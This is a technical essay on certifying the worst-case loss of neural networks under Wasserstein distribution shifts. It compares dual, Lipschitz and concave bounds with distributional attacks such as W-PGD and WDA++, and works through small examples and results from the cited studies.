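At $\gamma=1$, the search gets stuck on the flat part of the loss near the data. It returns little more than the budget term, $\gamma\rho^2=2.25$, which is less than half the true worst-case loss.

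Cert-DG would then lower $\gamma$, since the examples have used little of their budget. Once $\gamma$ falls below about 0.006, the penalty no longer keeps the examples near the data, and they move far across the boundary. Cert-DG then raises $\gamma$ until the average squared move is back to 2.25. It can converge with both examples 1.5 units from where they started and $\gamma\approx3.31$. The run appears to be finished, but its result of 5.01 is still too low. The worst-case distribution leaves 44% of the data in place and moves the other 56% by 2 units, which gives a loss of 5.63.

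If the search succeeds, a badly chosen $\gamma$ makes the certified loss too high. At $\gamma=12.5$ the search is reliable, but the bound is five times the worst-case loss. With $\gamma$ fixed at this value, as in the certificates of Sinha and colleagues, the bound is exact only at a radius of about 0.00002. For a confident ERM model at any useful radius, the choice may therefore be between a $\gamma$ that makes the search reliable but the bound loose, and a better $\gamma$ at which the search is unreliable.

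Limits on $\gamma$ in the code can also loosen the bound. Mehra and colleagues let $\gamma$ range from almost zero to 100 when they certify error rates. Suppose that a network gives every example a margin of 0.05 and the radius is 0.01. The exact worst-case error is $0.01^2/0.05^2=4\%$, which the bound reaches at $\gamma=400$. With $\gamma$ capped at 100, the best bound is 76%. Whether the cap matters depends on the scale of the features, which differs between networks.

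### What a finished search proves

Rearranging the terms of Cert-DG's result gives

$$\text{result}=\text{average loss at the moved features}+\gamma\,\big(\rho^2-\text{average squared move}\big).$$

If the examples have used exactly their budget, the last term is zero and the result is the model's loss on an actual distribution of features inside the ball. This holds even if the search missed the worst moves, as with the 5.01 in the example.

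A finished run can show that a damaging distribution exists without establishing an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Mehra and colleagues designed Cert-DG to produce moves with an average squared length of $\rho^2$. If their runs came close to that target, the high losses they report are real losses on distributions of features, though the true worst case may be higher. If a run leaves part of the budget unused, the result exceeds the loss on some distribution in the ball by at most $\gamma$ times the unused part.

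### A check without gradient ascent

A linear last layer also allows a calculation that cannot stop at the wrong peak. Let $s_j(z)$ be the score of class $j$ minus the score of the correct class $y_0$, so that $s_{y_0}(z)=0$. With $K$ classes, cross-entropy is $\log\sum_j e^{s_j(z)}$, which is at least the largest $s_j(z)$ and exceeds it by at most $\log K$. Each $s_j$ is linear in the features, so its best move has an exact formula:

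$$\sup_z\big\{s_j(z)-\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2\big\}=s_j(z_0)+\frac{\|w_j-w_{y_0}\|^2}{4\gamma}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the row of $W$ for class $j$. Taking the largest of these $K$ values for each example, averaging over the examples, adding $\gamma\rho^2$ and minimising over $\gamma$ gives a lower bound on the worst-case cross-entropy. Adding $\log K$ to this lower bound gives an upper bound.

For the one-weight model at radius 1.5, the interval runs from 5.63 to 6.32. The search result of 5.01 is below this interval, so it can't be a valid certificate. With the seven classes of PACS, the interval would be 1.95 wide, which is too wide to be much use in judging a certified loss of 2.14 but narrow enough to test one of 11.57.

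Hinge loss needs no allowance for $\log K$ because it is already the maximum of several linear functions. It is zero for examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough score difference and rises linearly otherwise. Mehra and colleagues note that linear programming can certify such losses accurately, but they use gradient steps on a modified version. The ordinary hinge loss has no slope at well-classified examples, so a gradient search would never leave them. The modified version adds a small slope there, which lets the search move away from those examples, but the function still has a kink and can have two peaks.

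Error rates are even simpler. An example's margin in feature space is the smallest value of $-s_j(z_0)/\|w_j-w_{y_0}\|$ over the wrong classes. Mehra and colleagues instead use an attack to search for the nearest misclassified points, and it succeeds on more than 95% of examples. When the attack finds a misclassified point that isn't the nearest, it overestimates the margin and so underestimates the certified error.

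### Features that no input produces

A distribution of features can be inside the ball even if no input produces those features. Suppose a network computes two features from a number $x$, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and makes an error when their sum reaches 3. All the source data are at $x=0$, where both features are zero. The nearest misclassified point in feature space is $(1.5,\,1.5)$, at a distance of 2.12, but no $x$ makes both features positive. The nearest misclassified points that an input can produce are $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, at a distance of 3. With a radius of 1, the worst-case error is 22% over all features and 11% over the features that inputs can produce.

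The difference grows with the number of features. With 100 features, only one of which can be positive at a time, and the same rule for errors, the nearest misclassified point is only 0.3 away. The worst-case error over all feature distributions in the ball is then 100%, and the bound is tight. But the feature distributions that inputs can produce still have an error of at most 11%, so for them the bound is about nine times too high.

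Mehra and colleagues tested how much this matters with their input-space search, where every set of moved features comes from an actual array of pixels. For WM and G2DM networks trained on Rotated MNIST, this search found losses very similar to those from the feature search, and the difference was even smaller after DR-DG training. They concluded that searching over features does not greatly overestimate the worst-case loss.

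If the image search used its budget exactly, it also found a distribution that attains its reported loss. The similarity is then good evidence that arrays of pixels can produce features about as damaging as those Cert-DG found. It is weaker evidence about the two worst-case losses, because both searches can stop below the maximum. If the true values were 9 over all features and 5 over images, and each search stopped at 4, the results would still agree. The image search is especially likely to stop below its maximum because it has to optimise through the whole network. The test also covered only one dataset and no model trained by plain ERM.

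### Error from the sample

Mehra and colleagues use the error term from Sinha and colleagues to account for the difference between the sample and the source. Guarantees of this kind hold for every model that training could have produced, so the error term grows with the size of the model class. One measure of this size is the covering number, the smallest number of models that can be chosen so that every model in the class is close to at least one of them. Large networks have enormous covering numbers, which can make the error term larger than any loss we would care about.

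Chu gives an example with a related measure, Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class of models can fit random noise. For a network with the width and depth of the language model GPT-3 and a billion examples, one standard bound contains a term of about 365 before constants, and a bound on an error rate is useless above 1.

The radius can account for the sampling error instead, if the ball around the sample is large enough to contain the true source. But in $n$ dimensions, the required radius shrinks only like $N^{-1/n}$ for $N$ examples. Chu puts this factor at 0.998 for the GPT-3 example. Even with 128 features, increasing $N$ from a thousand to a million lowers it only from 0.95 to 0.90. A certificate for a ball this large reflects the difficulty of sampling in many dimensions more than it reflects the model.

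For a single trained model, it is much easier to choose $\gamma$ on some examples and compute the bound on others that were not used for training or for choosing $\gamma$. The average surrogate is then an ordinary sample mean. For error rates, the surrogate lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error to 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few rare examples outside the sample could make the population average much higher.

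### Bounds from the steepest slope

Many certificates use a Lipschitz constant $L$ of the loss instead of searching for the worst case. This limits the rise in average loss to $L\rho$. The bound is valid, but it assumes the adversary can use the steepest slope of the loss, wherever that slope occurs.

Le and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which this assumption fails. All the data are at $x=2$, and the loss is $|x|$ when $|x|\le1$ and $\frac12|x|+\frac12$ otherwise. The steepest slope is 1, so the Lipschitz bound on the increase is $\rho$. But moving the data outwards from $x=2$ raises the loss at a rate of only $\frac12$. To gain from the slope of 1, the data would have to move past zero and up the other side, which raises the loss less per unit of distance than moving outwards does. The true worst-case increase is therefore $\frac12\rho$, half the Lipschitz bound.

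Deep networks add another source of slack, because their exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. The quick method is to multiply the constants of the layers, which assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Le and colleagues describe such products as typically loose for deep networks. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged and have a constant of 1. Ten layers alternating in this way also leave every input unchanged, but their product is ten billion.

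Le and colleagues derive a bound for transformers by multiplying the constants of the modules. The constant for attention can grow like the square root of the input size $n$, so with $H$ layers the bound can grow like $n^{H/2}$. If $n$ is 100 and there are 12 layers, this factor alone is a trillion, which is too large for the bound to show whether the model is fragile.

For ReLU networks, Le and colleagues compute tighter bounds from the regions of input space in which each unit stays either on or off. The network is linear in each region, so its slope there is easy to calculate. Their upper bound uses the steepest slope in any region. Their lower bound uses only directions in which a region continues forever, because an adversary can move a tiny share of the data very far in such a direction while the loss keeps rising at the region's slope in that direction. The two bounds are equal if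 the steepest region continues forever in its steepest direction. They were equal for a network with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units. Larger networks have too many regions to check, so Le and colleagues compute a weaker lower bound for them from the regions that contain the data.

These bounds are for the $W_1$ ball, so they can be looser for the smaller $W_2$ ball. For the one-weight model with $w=10$ at radius 0.1, the Lipschitz bound is exact for $W_1$ but forty times too high for $W_2$.

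### Bounds that follow the growth of the loss

A Lipschitz bound grows linearly with distance, but many losses and layers level off. Chu replaces the straight line with a curve that, at every distance $t$, is at least as high as the largest increase in loss from moving any example by up to $t$. The curve must also be concave, so that an adversary gains nothing by dividing the budget unevenly among examples. The lowest such curve, evaluated at the budget, gives an upper bound called the concave certificate.

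Computing this curve for a whole network is usually too hard, so Chu also derives a looser curve for each layer, called its adversarial score, and combines the layers one after another. The gain can be large for layers whose output is bounded. A normalisation layer, for example, rescales a list of $n$ features to a roughly fixed length. Moving its input by $t$ changes its output by at most

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2/4n+c}},$$

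where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The Lipschitz bound is $t/\sqrt c$. With 100 features, $c=10^{-5}$ and $t=1$, the Lipschitz bound is 316 and the adversarial score is about 20. The score never rises above 20, because the output always stays within a sphere of radius 10.

Softmax, sigmoid and tanh layers also have scores below their Lipschitz bounds, as does the attention map for bounded inputs. But Chu finds that the score equals the Lipschitz bound for linear layers, ReLU units and cross-entropy. In a ReLU classifier made only of these parts, combining the scores gives the same product of layer constants as before, so the method does not tighten layer-by-layer certificates for one of the most common kinds of ERM network.

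Chu compared the bounds on a favourable case, a network with two layers of 16 tanh units trained to predict travel times to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 points on its road network. At budgets up to 0.001, the adversarial score stayed below the Lipschitz bound and levelled off as the budget grew, while the Lipschitz bound kept rising. Chu calls the improvement significant but shows it only as curves. The gradient estimate fluctuated more during training. All three measures rose as the training loss fell, so the certified loss grew during training even with the tighter bound.

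### The comparison with single inputs

Mehra and colleagues compare their results with certificates for single inputs, which give a radius around the input within which the prediction can't change. They note that ERM models also get small radii. Whether this supports their argument depends on how loose those certificates are.

For a given radius, verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate rules out any change of prediction. Attacked accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack. True robust accuracy lies between them. If verified and attacked accuracy are far apart, the certificate may be loose, the attack may be weak, or both.

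A small network shows how wide this gap can be. It has one input $x$ and two hidden units, $\max(0,20x+100)$ and $\max(0,20x+99)$. Its score is the first minus the second, and the prediction is correct while the score is positive. As $x$ decreases from 0, the score stays at exactly 1 until $x=-4.95$, then falls to 0 at $x=-5$, where the prediction first changes.

Interval bound propagation, a common way of certifying single inputs, computes a range for each unit and combines the ranges as if the units could vary independently. For moves of up to 0.1, the first unit lies between 98 and 102 and the second between 97 and 101. The lower bound on the score is then $98-101=-3$, so the method can't certify the prediction. It succeeds only up to a radius of 0.025, which is 1/200 of the true margin. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 40, which gives the same radius.

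Another network could produce the same score near the data with a single unit that ignores the input and always outputs 1. The interval method certifies this network at any radius. If all the test data were at $x=0$, both networks would have 100% attacked accuracy at radius 0.1, but the first would have 0% verified accuracy and the second 100%. ERM doesn't distinguish between them. Training that minimises the interval bound would favour the second, so a certifiably trained network can have much less slack as well as wider margins.

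For their comparison, Mehra and colleagues cite work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. With noise of standard deviation 1, if 75% of the copies get the right label, the vote is certain to stay correct when the input moves by up to 0.67. No larger radius can be guaranteed from the 75% alone. Suppose the input is one-dimensional and the underlying classifier is right exactly when a copy is within 1.15 of the original. That classifier also labels 75% of the copies correctly, but the vote stays correct for moves of up to 1.12, so the small certified radius doesn't show that a damaging input exists just beyond it.

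The analogy therefore supports the observation that ERM models get small certificates, but not the claim that damaging distributions must exist. The moved features that Cert-DG produces are better evidence for that claim.

### Separating slack from real loss

One can find out how much of a high certified loss is slack by comparing a reliable upper bound with a loss that some distribution in the ball attains.

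1. Specify the distance, the radius and the space in which examples move. Check that the certificate is for this ball and not for a larger one.
2. Centre the ball on held-out examples, and keep some of them apart for choosing $\gamma$.
3. Compute an upper bound that doesn't depend on gradient ascent. If examples move only in front of a linear last layer, use the exact formulas for error rates or hinge loss, or the interval of width $\log K$ for cross-entropy. Otherwise, use the tightest Lipschitz or concave bound available.
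4. Minimise the bound over $\gamma$ without a cap, and check that the best value isn't at the edge of the range searched.
5. Run the search from several starting points, including the features of examples from other classes. For each run, record the average loss after the moves and the average squared distance moved. Keep the highest loss among the runs that stay within the budget.
6. If the search moved features, repeat it over inputs to find out how much of that loss real inputs can produce.

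The slack in an upper bound, meaning how far it exceeds the true worst-case loss, is at most the bound minus the highest loss found. For the one-weight model at radius 1.5, the upper bound is 6.32, and moving both examples by 1.5 gave a loss of 5.01. The slack is therefore at most 1.31, and the true worst-case loss is between 5.01 and 6.32. The model would certainly fail if the highest acceptable loss were 4, and would pass if it were 7. A limit of 6 falls inside the range, so a better calculation would be needed to tell whether the model passes.

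If the upper bound is high but the search finds little, the bound may be weak, as with the two hidden units that cancel, or the search may be stuck on a flat part of the loss, as with the confident logistic model. For a small ReLU network, calculating the slopes region by region can show which explanation is right. In the network with the cancelling units, this shows that the score doesn't change near the data.

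## How much of the certified loss can be reached by building a bad distribution?

If an attack builds a distribution inside the ball, the loss on that distribution is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A stronger attack raises this bound, which leaves a smaller possible gap between the worst-case loss and the certified loss.

For a test set of $n$ examples with distribution $\hat P$, Sinha and colleagues set out the order of the relevant quantities. In the notation used here, it is

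$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\sup_{\|x-x_i\|\le\rho}\ell(x,y_i)\;\le\;\sup_{P:\,W_2(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho^2+\frac1n\sum_i\phi_\gamma(x_i,y_i).$$

From left to right, these are the loss under the best possible pointwise attack, the worst-case loss and the dual bound.

On a deep network, an attack such as PGD usually finds less loss than even the left side. If it finds much less than a certificate allows, the search may be poor, the bound may be loose, or the gap may arise because pointwise attacks search a smaller set than the certificate covers. A distributional attack searches the same ball as the certificate, so only a poor search or a loose bound can explain the difference.

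### Sharing the budget by slope

Bai, He and colleagues pointed out in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) that earlier papers trained networks against distributional shifts but still tested them with pointwise attacks. They introduced Wasserstein projected gradient descent (W-PGD), which works as follows in the $W_2$ ball.

1. Compute the slope of the loss at each image.
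2. Move each image in the direction that raises its loss fastest, by a distance proportional to its slope.
3. Multiply all the moves by one common factor so that their root-mean-square length equals the radius.
4. Repeat, 50 times in the main experiments.

Each image's step length is proportional to its slope, which is the best small move according to the gradient expansion. In the $W_\infty$ ball, every image instead gets the same step length, and the method becomes ordinary PGD.

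The attack's success depends heavily on which loss it maximises. Bai and colleagues attacked leading networks from RobustBench with a limit of 8/255 on pixel changes. AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong pointwise attacks, left an average accuracy of 57.66%. W-PGD left 61.32% with cross-entropy and 79.00% with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss based on the differences between class scores. The $W_2$ ball contains every distribution a pointwise attack can produce, so with both losses W-PGD failed to find the most damaging distribution in the ball.

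Bai and colleagues reasoned that an attack shouldn't use its perturbation budget on images that the network already misclassifies. They changed the DLR loss to be zero on those images, which cut the average accuracy to 45.46%. With a Euclidean limit of 0.5, accuracy was 75.78% under AutoAttack and 61.69% under the improved W-PGD.

W-PGD calculates a new position for each test image. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) instead looks for a continuous map that transforms the whole source distribution into a worst-case one. The map can also be applied to examples outside the test set.

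### Spending the budget on the cheapest examples

The Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) of Le and colleagues leaves part of each example's probability where it was:

$$P_{\text{adv}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\Big(1-\frac1{\kappa}\Big)\delta_{x_i}+\frac1{\kappa}\,\delta_{x_i'}\Big].$$

Here $\delta_x$ is a unit of probability at $x$, and $x_i'$ is the moved version of $x_i$. With $\kappa=1$, all the probability moves and the attack is pointwise. With $\kappa=2$, half of the probability moves, and that half can go $\sqrt2$ times as far in the $W_2$ ball and twice as far in the $W_1$ ball.

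Splitting every example equally can waste the budget. For the four points at $\rho=0.5$ in the $W_2$ ball, $\kappa=2$ lets half of each point's probability move about 0.71. Only the moved half of the nearest point reaches the boundary, so the error is 12.5%, half of what the pointwise attack achieves. With $\kappa=2$ the accuracy also can't fall below half its original value, because half of the probability never moves.

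WDA++ chooses the share separately for each example.

1. Follow the gradient away from the image, with no limit on distance, until the network's prediction changes.
2. Search between the last correctly classified point and the first misclassified one to find where the prediction changes, and record the distance from the original image.
3. Sort the images by this distance.
4. Move whole images, nearest first, until the remaining budget is too small for the next one. Move only the share of that image that the budget covers.

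Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved this greedy procedure optimal, so WDA++ would find the exact worst-case error of any network if its recorded distances were the true margins. In practice, the gradient path may miss the nearest misclassified point, which makes the recorded distance too long. To save time, Le and colleagues also consider only the highest-scoring wrong classes, five on CIFAR-10 and twenty on ImageNet, which can lengthen the distances further.

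The table gives the accuracy of two networks under each attack. WRN-94-16 is a CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, attacked at radius 8/255. MeanSparse Swin-L is an ImageNet network by Amini and colleagues, attacked at radius 4/255. Both were designed to resist pointwise attacks.

| Attack | Ball | WRN-94-16 | MeanSparse Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.68% | 78.80% |
| AutoAttack | $W_\infty$ | 73.71% | 58.92% |
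| WDA, $\kappa=2$ | $W_2$ | 77.09% | 65.28% |
| W-PGD | $W_2$ | 58.71% | 54.56% |
| WDA++ | $W_2$ | 46.46% | 38.35% |
| WDA, $\kappa=2$ | $W_1$ | 65.25% | 59.83% |
| WDA++ | $W_1$ | 32.90% | 25.25% |

The worst-case error of WRN-94-16 in the $W_2$ ball is thus at least 53.54%, about twice the error under AutoAttack. WDA++ reaches this error without moving images very far. It makes the network misclassify an extra 47.22% of the data, so the budget limits the root-mean-square move of those images to about 11.6/255, roughly one and a half times the pointwise limit. The attack stays within the budget by not moving the images that are hardest to attack.

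That also explains most of WDA++'s advantage over W-PGD. Le and colleagues note that W-PGD rescales all its moves together, so images on which it can't fool the model still use up budget. They also stress that WDA++ can split an example's probability between two places, but it does this for at most one image, which changes the accuracy on a test set of 10,000 by at most 0.01 percentage points.

WDA++ sometimes has only a small advantage over W-PGD. With a Euclidean limit of 0.5, WDA++ lowered accuracy to 68.10% on one CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues, while W-PGD lowered it to 68.65%.

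Better searches continue to lower these figures. In the $W_2$ ball, the small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 84.59% to 27.38% under WDA++, and to 25.19% under the search in Le and colleagues' revised paper. Le and colleagues also took the perturbed images that W-PGD had found and recalculated how much probability to move to each. This alone lowered accuracy below that of W-PGD, so part of the improvement comes from allocating the budget better and part from finding closer misclassified points.

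### High error does not prove high cross-entropy

These attacks measure accuracy, while many certificates bound cross-entropy. An attack on accuracy gives a weak lower bound on cross-entropy. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the right class a probability of at most ½, so the loss on that image is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. An error of 53.54% therefore implies only that the worst-case cross-entropy of WRN-94-16 is at least 0.37.

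Fooling the network on every image would guarantee an average cross-entropy of only 0.69, far below the certified losses of about 2 to 12 that Mehra and colleagues reported. WDA++ stops as soon as the prediction changes, when the loss on that image is close to this minimum. To reach a high cross-entropy, an attack has to move fewer images further past the decision boundary, as the best attack on the confident one-weight model does.

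Cross-entropy and the zero-one loss can also rank models differently by robustness. Le and colleagues proved that a loss ranks models in the same order as the error rate, for all data and at every radius, only if it is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy doesn't have this form. On CIFAR-10, they found pairs of trained networks in which, under their attack, the network with the lower error rate had the higher cross-entropy. An attack on accuracy and a certificate for cross-entropy therefore can't be used as the two ends of one interval.

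### When the upper and lower slopes meet

For cross-entropy in the $W_1$ ball, the region-by-region bounds that Le and colleagues proved for ReLU networks are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+l\rho\;\le\;\sup_{P:\,W_1(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+L\rho.$$

With Euclidean distance, the upper slope is $L=\sqrt2\,\max_D\|J_D\|$, where the matrix $J_D$ contains the slopes of the class scores in region $D$. The lower slope $l$ is the fastest rate at which a wrong class's score can increase relative to the right class's score as the input moves forever in one direction without leaving a region.

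The lower bound comes from an explicit distribution, which moves a share $\eta=N\rho/t$ of the probability of one of the $N$ examples a distance $t$ in the direction where the loss grows fastest. The average distance moved over the whole dataset is $(\eta/N)\,t=\rho$, which uses the budget exactly. When $t$ is very large, the loss at the new point is about $lt$, so the average loss rises by about $(\eta/N)\,lt=l\rho$.

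A steepest region that continues forever in its steepest direction makes $l$ and $L$ equal only if the steepest combination of scores there is a difference between two classes. Otherwise $l$ and $L$ can differ for a trivial reason. For example, a network with class scores $105x$ and $95x$ gives the same probabilities as one with scores $5x$ and $-5x$, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. The loss never rises faster than 10 per unit of distance in either network, and $l=10$ for both. But $L$ is about 200 for the first network and 10 for the second.

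The construction also requires an unbounded input space. The share $\eta$ can't exceed 1, so $t$ must be at least $N\rho$. This minimum is about 314 for 10,000 images and a radius of 8/255, but two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1 in any pixel. An attacker could spread the budget over many images, but each would still have to stay within the pixel range, where the loss may rise at a rate lower than $l$. An increase of $l\rho$ is therefore not guaranteed for real images, although $L\rho$ remains a valid upper limit.

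Le and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with smooth activations, using the slope that the loss approaches far along a ray.

### Ordinarily trained networks

The networks in the table resist pointwise attacks to some extent, so their results don't show how networks trained by ERM would perform. Bai and colleagues excluded RobustBench's two ordinarily trained "Standard" networks from their results because "they are not robust to any attacks".

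If a pointwise attack of size $\rho$ can fool an ordinary network on every image, the worst-case error in the $W_2$ ball of radius $\rho$ is 100%, so a certified error of 100% is exact. At the radii that benchmarks use, a very high certified error for such a network is probably close to the true worst-case error, and any large gap between the two would have to appear at much smaller radii.

Bai and colleagues ran one experiment at such a radius. They took 1,000 ImageNet images that a network classified correctly and applied the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. It succeeded on every image, with a root-mean-square change of 0.000711, less than a fifth of one step on the 255-step scale of pixel values. They then ran W-PGD within a $W_2$ ball of exactly that radius, and the network misclassified 934 of the 1,000 images.

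The model has zero accuracy on the images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, and these images form a distribution inside the ball. The worst-case error is therefore exactly 100%, and W-PGD fell 6.6 percentage points short of it. The ball's radius is the pixel-space counterpart of $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, the unit that Mehra and colleagues use to measure distances between features.

The paper doesn't name the network, but it was probably trained in the ordinary way, because its margins are small. The root-mean-square change was 0.000711, so at most two of the 1,000 images can have a margin of 4/255 or more. By comparison, MeanSparse Swin-L still classified 58.92% of images correctly when AutoAttack could change every pixel by up to 4/255.

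The experiment also gives a lower bound on the worst-case error at smaller radii. This error is a concave function of the squared radius, and in this experiment it rises from 0% to 100% by a radius of 0.000711. It must therefore be at least 25% at half that radius and at least 1% at a tenth of it. The true values could be much higher if many images lie very close to the boundary.

There is less evidence on ERM for cross-entropy. The MNIST experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives a lower bound for the ERM model but no upper bound.

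### Certificates and attacks for the same model

Measuring slack requires a certificate and an attack for the same model, ball and loss. The next table shows what each study provides.

| Study | Networks | Upper bound | Loss on a built distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | WRM, on points in a plane and MNIST | Dual bound, $W_2$ | Yes, same ball and loss |
| Le and colleagues | One small ReLU network | $L\rho$, $W_1$ | Yes, and the bounds are equal |
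| Le and colleagues | Robust image networks | None reported with the attacks | Accuracy, $W_1$ and $W_2$ |
| Bai and colleagues | Robust image networks | Estimate for small radii only | Accuracy, $W_2$ |
| Mehra and colleagues | Domain-generalisation networks | Depends on the gradient search | Yes, if the search used its budget exactly |

None of these studies gives a two-sided interval for a large ERM network.

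Sinha and colleagues come closest to bounding the worst-case loss from both sides on real images. For their robustly trained MNIST model, they plot the dual bound beside the loss after a search has moved the test examples. The loss found by the search is a valid lower bound on the worst-case loss around the test set, even if the search misses the worst moves. The search was fairly reliable, since the function it maximises was strongly concave for 98% of the training examples at the $\gamma$ used in training. This supports their finding that the dual bound is almost tight near the radius reached in training.

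Bai and colleagues' estimate is much faster than an attack. Let $V(\rho)$ be the worst-case loss at radius $\rho$, and let $W$ be the average loss on the images that the network already gets wrong. For small $\rho$, they show that

$$\frac{\text{worst-case accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}\;\ge\;1-\frac{V(\rho)-V(0)}{W-V(0)}+o(\rho).$$

If the worst-case loss rises a tenth of the way from its original value to $W$, the network should lose at most about a tenth of its accuracy. For one common type of network, the estimates took 0.55 seconds per 100 images, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack.

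The estimate isn't a certificate, because the neglected term may be large. At a pointwise limit of 8/255, the supposed lower bound on accuracy was higher than the actual accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the gradient formula, which underestimates $V(\rho)$ at that distance. They also assume that small attacks rarely succeed, which is a poor assumption for an ordinary network.

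One could bound an ERM network's worst-case error rate from below and above by running the greedy procedure of WDA++ twice, first with the distances found by an attack and then with certified radii for individual images. The attack distances give a lower bound because they can only overestimate an image's margin, and the certified radii give an upper bound because they can only underestimate it.

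Suppose an attack overestimates the margin of each of the four points by 20%, and a certificate guarantees only half of each margin. At radius 0.5 in the $W_2$ ball, the greedy procedure gives 36.1% with the attack's distances and 67.2% with the certified ones. The true value, 43.75%, lies between them.

These bounds are less useful for an ERM network if its single-input certificates are very small, as they often are. The upper bound reaches 100% when the ball's radius equals the root-mean-square certified radius, while the lower bound reaches 100% at the root-mean-square distance found by the attack. If the certified radii are a hundred times smaller than the attack's distances, the upper bound is uninformative at most of the radii where the true worst-case error is still unknown.

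## Could the worst-case distribution occur, and would it do harm?

Mehra and colleagues equate a lower worst-case loss with "reducing the risk of failure of these models in the wild". For a high certified loss to indicate such a risk, four things must be true of the distribution behind it:

- It exists inside the ball.
- Its labels are right, so the model's wrong answers really are wrong.
- Something could produce it, such as an attacker or a change in the world.
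- The model's mistakes on it are costly.

A tight certificate proves only that some distributions have a loss close to the certified value. The duality formula contains no information about whether the labels are right, what could produce the shift, or how much harm the model's mistakes would do. These all depend on the task.

### What a worst-case distribution looks like

The worst-case distribution around a finite sample is concentrated on a finite number of points, whose locations depend on the loss. A moved example stops on the decision boundary under the zero-one loss, but moves past it under cross-entropy because the loss continues to rise.

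The worst-case distribution also depends on the model's parameters. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes the worst case as the source distribution after an adversarial map has moved every input. Two networks trained on the same photographs have different maps and therefore different worst-case distributions, whereas a natural shift such as a week of fog gives both the same foggy photographs.

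### High loss with few errors

In the logistic model with weight $w=10$, the two examples are at $+1$ and $-1$ and the boundary is at 0. The source loss is almost zero. If an adversary can move the data an average distance of 0.1, the worst-case cross-entropy is about 1.0. The adversary can use this budget by moving a share $0.1/t$ of the data a distance $t$, across the boundary.

| Share moved | Distance | Error rate | Cross-entropy |
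|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 2 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1% | 0.99 |

For moves of length $t \ge 2$, the cross-entropy is almost exactly $1-1/t$ and the error rate is $0.1/t$, so the loss approaches the certified value only as the error rate approaches zero. The distribution with the most errors has 10% of the data on the boundary and a cross-entropy of only 0.07.

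In the last row of the table, the model agrees with the label on 999 inputs out of 1,000, but its loss on the remaining one is so large that the average cross-entropy is 0.99. A model that gives both classes equal probability has a lower loss, 0.69, so the average alone could wrongly suggest that the model has stopped working.

The effect is milder in the squared-distance ball. At radius 0.1, the model's error rate is 0.25% on the distribution with the highest cross-entropy, although the adversary could raise it to 1% with a different distribution.

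If harm means wrong decisions, the error rate is the loss to certify. When some mistakes cost more than others, the certificate can include those costs. Let $C_j$ be the cost of answering $j$ for a given example, and let $d_j$ be the distance to the nearest point where the model gives that answer. For an example that the model classifies correctly, the robust surrogate in the squared-distance ball is

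$$\max\Big\{0,\ \max_j\big(C_j-\gamma d_j^2\big)\Big\}.$$

Suppose a missed tumour does 20 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. Moving a tumour scan across the boundary from distance 3 then does $20/3^2\approx2.2$ units of harm per unit of budget, while moving a healthy scan across from distance 1 does only 1. An adversary trying to do the most harm would therefore move the tumour scan first, but a certificate for the error rate is calculated as if the healthy scan moves first.

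Cross-entropy is a sensible measure of harm when people use the predicted probabilities directly, for example to set insurance premiums, because a confident mistake then does more harm than a less confident one. But few real harms grow without limit as cross-entropy does. A bounded score would stop one extreme input from dominating the certificate.

### When the "error" is the right answer

Every input in the ball keeps its original label however far it moves. In the logistic example, an input labelled $+1$ can move to $-9$ or $-99$, far into the other class's side.

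Suppose the true label is the sign of $x$. The model is then correct everywhere except at 0, so no realistic shift in the inputs could make it fail. Its certified worst-case error is nevertheless 10%, and its certified cross-entropy is still 1.0. The certificate is tight, but it is computed with the wrong labels for the moved inputs.

A perfect classifier on any task also has a high certified error beyond a certain radius. Its decision boundaries lie exactly where the true label changes, so an adversary with enough budget can move examples across them, and the classifier's new answers count as errors even though they are correct.

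Sinha and colleagues showed this effect with handwritten digits. They altered an image of an 8 until each of five models misclassified it. The ERM model and two of the adversarially trained models, including WRM, answered 3, while the other two answered 2 and 0. They found that WRM's mistakes looked reasonable to the human eye, for this digit and others, because the alterations had turned one digit into another. The other models' mistakes looked reasonable less consistently, if at all.

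If the altered image now looks like a 3, WRM's answer is right and the certificate wrongly counts it as an error, but the error is real if the image still looks like an 8. The comparison relied on visual judgement of a few images, but it suggests that wrong labels account for more of the certified loss in robustly trained models than in ERM models.

This objection is weak for ERM models when the radius is small. In Vardi and colleagues' fragile ReLU network, moving an example by about 1.4 changed the prediction, although the nearest other example was about 141 away. The pixel changes in Bai and colleagues' ImageNet experiment were almost certainly too small to alter what an image shows.

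A very large perturbation may leave an input with no correct label. Sinha and colleagues warn that attacks allowed to change every pixel by a large amount can make images unrecognisable.

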